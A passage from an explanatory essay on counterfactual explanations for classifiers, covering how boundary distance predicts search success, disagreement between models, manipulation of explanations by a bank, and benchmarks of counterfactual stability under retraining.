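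Such large differences are surprising for a linear head. Its training loss has no separate local minima, so with weight decay, different starting weights should lead to nearly the same head if training runs long enough. The researchers used early stopping based on validation accuracy and trained for at most 100 passes through the data. Some of the variation may therefore come from heads that were accurate enough but had not converged.

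They also changed the strength of weight decay, which penalises large weights. This moved the boundary closer to or further from the data with little effect on accuracy. Success fell as the average distance to the boundary rose. Heads that resembled a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, tended to have higher success and shorter distances to the boundary.

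### What predicts success

Gemou and colleagues predict success from two quantities. One is the distance to the boundary, which they compute with the first-order formula given earlier. The other is how well the data support the target class near the input, which they measure as the distance from the input's embedding to the 20th-nearest example of that class. Boundary distance predicted success on held-out examples much better than accuracy or loss did, and adding the second quantity improved the prediction further on all the datasets.

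For a linear head, it would be strange if boundary distance didn't predict success, because the first-order formula is then exact. The search is also very simple in this case. Let w_t and w_s be the head's weights for the target and source classes. Each step adds a multiple of w_t to the embedding, so the search follows a straight line, and moving a distance r along it lowers the margin by

r · w_t · (w_t − w_s) / ‖w_t‖

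Whether the embedding reaches the target class therefore depends only on the margin, the head's weights and the limits of the search. Nearby training examples can help predict success only because they are correlated with the margin or the weights, so the result doesn't show that nearby data makes a class easier to reach.

The formula also shows that a search can fail even when there is a counterfactual nearby. The shortest way to the boundary is along w_t − w_s, but the search moves along w_t. If a head's weights are half as long, the boundary is the same but the search takes steps half as long, so it may run out of steps before reaching the boundary. An auditor using this method could mistake a limit of the search for a property of the model.

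Nearby data matters more directly for whether a flip is realistic. The researchers distinguish flips that end close to examples of the target class from flips that end in sparse regions. In an MNIST example, an ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and ended at a distance of 11.32 from examples of 3. When they added a penalty for distance from such examples, the search succeeded and ended at a distance of 6.06. But they also rescaled the step size and the maximum distance, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

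Each of these searches ends at an embedding that the encoder might not produce from any image or text. Gemou and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their results may not carry over to networks that learn the encoder and the boundary together. They show that accuracy doesn't determine how far embeddings are from the boundary, but they don't measure how much the counterfactual images a person would see differ between models.

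### Two accurate models of the same data

Counterfactuals can also differ between kinds of model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a gradient-boosted tree (a sum of many small decision trees) and a logistic regression on German credit data. They chose one typical applicant who received the same decision from both models and generated a varied set of counterfactuals for the boosted tree. Fewer than half of these also changed the logistic regression's decision.

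This small experiment used only one applicant, and a varied set of counterfactuals probably includes less obvious ones than the single closest counterfactual. A second, more striking example uses breast cancer data. A linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single variable, while a random forest had none, although both models had similarly low test errors. A doctor who asked which measurement would have changed the diagnosis would find many answers with the linear regression and none with the random forest.

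### When someone wants a particular explanation

A bank that doesn't want its decisions questioned could exploit this instability. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* reports that designers can manipulate the results of all four counterfactual methods it tested, including Wachter and colleagues' search and DiCE. The designer in this scenario knows which method an auditor will use and trains the network with that method in mind. The paper tested only neural networks, and it leaves open whether the manipulation would still work if the auditor used a different method. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) concludes that people can use either type of explanation to hide undesirable aspects of a model.

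Gradient heat maps are also vulnerable to small changes in the input, which Artelt and colleagues note can alter a saliency map almost arbitrarily. Black and colleagues cite studies of this instability, including a 2019 paper by Dombrowski and others. Most of these studies involve deliberate attacks. In the earlier ripple example, moving an input by 0.0063 can change the slope from 6 to −4 while changing the margin by only 0.0063, so an attacker can reverse the explanation without noticeably affecting the prediction.

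A bank may be able to get the explanation it wants without an attack. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data. The bank can choose among these, and it also chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings. All of the counterfactuals may be true, so an applicant who suspects discrimination has no obvious way to challenge the bank for choosing one that mentions only her savings.

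They conclude that such explanations are useful when everyone has the same goal, as when developers debug a model, but useless or harmful when the person providing them has opposing interests. An examiner who can query a bank's model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

A direct test for discrimination can itself be a counterfactual, for example if the examiner changes only an applicant's sex and checks whether the decision changes. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests may resemble explanation methods, but stress that the examiner designs them. Their argument therefore counts more against letting the bank choose the explanation than against using counterfactuals. It would also help if the examiner chose the method only after the bank had fixed its model, because the bank then couldn't train the model against that method.

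### Going further past the boundary

The usual remedy for instability under retraining is to place the counterfactual farther past the boundary. Suppose applicants above the boundary are accepted, the boundary is currently at 0, and retraining shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. A counterfactual at 0.01 stays accepted in only 54% of retrainings. It has to be at 0.16 to stay accepted in 95%, and at 0.23 for 99%. Compared with the counterfactual at 0.01, the 95% version requires about 15% more change from an applicant who starts at −1, but 3.6 times as much from one who starts at −0.05.

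Distance from the original input is a less reliable guide to a counterfactual's stability when the boundary is curved. If the target class covers only the inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, moving from 0.1 to 0 takes the counterfactual away from the nearest boundary, but moving any further brings it closer to the boundary on the other side. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer. In their experiments, this distance explained at most 17% of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed, and 6% or less on five of the six datasets.

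They propose to look instead for a place where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. Their method, Stable Neighbor Search (SNS), starts from an existing counterfactual and searches within a set radius of it for the input x′ that maximises

∫₀¹ σ(t x′) dt

where σ is the probability of the target class and t x′ moves from an input of all zeros to x′. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that failed when the random seed changed, followed by their average Euclidean distance from the original input. The last column is for an earlier method that searches the latent space of a VAE.

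| Dataset | Minimum-distance search | Same search, then SNS | Latent-space search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% / 4.49 | 6% / 6.23 | 35% / 7.15 |
| Seizures | 77% / 8.23 | 13% / 9.60 | 11% / 13.66 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 49% / 0.06 | 0% / 0.21 | 6% / 1.07 |
| Warfarin dosing | 30% / 0.54 | 0% / 0.90 | 1% / 2.62 |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 61% / 0.11 | 0% / 1.71 | 15% / 1.35 |
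| Taiwanese credit | 72% / 2.65 | 4% / 4.68 | 20% / 4.24 |

SNS made the counterfactuals far more stable, but it also moved them farther from the original inputs. The increase in distance was small on the seizure data and about fifteenfold on HELOC. On some datasets, the minimum-distance search also missed much closer points where the prediction changes. On German credit, PGD found such points at an average distance of 1.02. Starting SNS from those points gave counterfactuals with a failure rate of 12% at a distance of 3.03, which is still closer than those from the minimum-distance search.

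The theory behind SNS is weaker than its results. Black and colleagues start from an objective that penalises steep changes in the output, but their simplifications lose most of that penalty. Under the simplified objective, an output that jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.05 scores 0.95, while one that rises steadily scores only 0.5, despite being much less steep. SNS probably works mainly because it finds inputs around which the network stays confident for some distance. Their theorem covers only retraining of the last layer. It bounds the change in an averaged gradient but, as they acknowledge, doesn't directly limit how often counterfactuals fail.

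### What the guarantees cover

Later methods offer guarantees, but each applies only to a certain kind of model change. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) allows the weights to change by any amount, as long as predictions on the data manifold change little. It defines a measure called Stability and proves that counterfactuals with a high enough value will probably remain valid after such changes. The measure depends on how steep the network can be near the counterfactual, which is often unknown, so in practice the method uses approximations. The assumption about the manifold suits realistic counterfactuals, but an adversarial one may lie off the manifold, where the assumption puts no limit on how much the retrained network's predictions can change.

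Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods against the same model changes. They trained five small networks on each of four tabular datasets and made 200 changed versions of every network, using changes including new random seeds, resampled training data, different architectures and small random shifts in the weights. The table shows six of the eight methods. Each cell gives the share of counterfactuals that survived, averaged over all the model changes, followed by the counterfactuals' average change per feature, scaled by how much the feature varies in the data.

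| Method | How it tries to be stable | Breast cancer | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | It doesn't | 67.8% / 1.16 | 52.1% / 0.44 |
| Nearest training example | It doesn't | 94.8% / 1.55 | 83.1% / 0.86 |
| APΔS | Tests random small shifts in the weights | 58.5% / 0.69 | 94.7% / 0.36 |
| RNCE | Certifies against all weight shifts up to 0.005 | 98.5% / 1.57 | 99.2% / 0.95 |
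| BetaRCE | Tests on 32 retrained networks | 97.0% / 1.86 | 97.8% / 0.92 |
| RobX, moderate | Requires a high and steady target probability nearby | 99.9% / 1.92 | 100.0% / 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher threshold | 100.0% / 2.62 | 100.0% / 1.37 |

The most stable counterfactuals were the furthest from the original input on every dataset. But the strict version of RobX produced more distant counterfactuals than the moderate version with practically no gain in stability. On HELOC, APΔS found counterfactuals that were both more stable and closer to the input than those from Wachter and colleagues' search, which suggests that a careful search can sometimes improve stability without requiring larger changes.

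APΔS did far worse on breast cancer. Its counterfactuals survived 94% of the small weight shifts it was designed for, but only 11% of retrainings with a new seed. Those shifts were probably too small, because Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated their size from short updates on reserved data. The weights moved by up to about 0.05 on HELOC, which had 829 reserved examples, but by less than 0.008 on breast cancer, which had 57. When the researchers estimated the shift from fully retrained networks instead, it was between 0.6 and 1, and APΔS found no counterfactuals in a small test. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, so a guarantee about weights is weak evidence that a counterfactual will survive retraining.

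RNCE's certificate also covers only small weight shifts, yet its counterfactuals survived nearly all the other changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that this survival comes from the way they retrained the networks and isn't part of the guarantee. They also show that excluding failed searches can make survival rates misleading. On a wine-quality dataset, only 72.8% of the counterfactuals proposed by a method called ROAR-LIME changed the original model's prediction. Of those, 93.1% survived, so 67.8% of requests led to a lasting counterfactual.

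The benchmark covers small networks and numerical features, so we don't know whether the results would be similar for images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another approach that returns a region of valid counterfactuals instead of a single point. This seems useful for loan applicants, who can rarely reach an exact income.

### A bad explanation or a fragile decision?

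When a counterfactual fails after retraining, the explanation may be at fault, or it may have correctly shown that the decision was fragile. The second interpretation is appealing because applicants would want to know if their result depended on a random seed.

However, a minimal counterfactual is close to the boundary by design, wherever the applicant started. In the example where the boundary moves by about 0.1, applicants at −1 and −0.05 both get a counterfactual at 0.01, which fails for 46% of retrained models. The decision about the first applicant almost never changes, while the decision about the second changes for 31% of the models, so we can't use the counterfactual's failure rate to identify which decision is fragile.

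In the benchmark, most decisions were much more stable than their explanations. Resampling the training data changed about 5% of the test predictions on average, and the other types of change altered fewer. But nearly half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search failed on HELOC.

A nearby counterfactual does not show that a decision is sensitive to ordinary errors in the data. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, measure this sensitivity by drawing random errors of the kind expected in practice and counting how often the class changes. On two small datasets, ranking predictions by this measure gave a different order from ranking them by distance to the nearest counterfactual. The distance does not account for how the boundary curves or which errors are likely.

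In images, the two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier photograph with a margin of 3, a change of length 1.7 in the worst direction was enough to reach the boundary. If the margin is linear, random noise ten times as long typically changes the margin by only about 0.17, so the noise would almost never flip the class.

Retraining the model several times and checking the original input is a better test of whether a decision is fragile. If the input's class changes, the decision is fragile. If only the counterfactual's class changes, the counterfactual is unreliable advice for someone who will face a later model. It can still correctly explain the model that made the decision, and a court that wants to know why that model refused a loan has little reason to consider later models.

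If an unstable counterfactual is realistic, there may also be real applicants much like it whose loan decisions depend on chance in the training process. A method that returns only stable counterfactuals would hide this. The bank could instead show several points along the path and the share of retrained models that accept each one. In the example, these shares would be 54% at 0.01, 84% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.2, and the applicant could decide how much extra effort to make for greater certainty.
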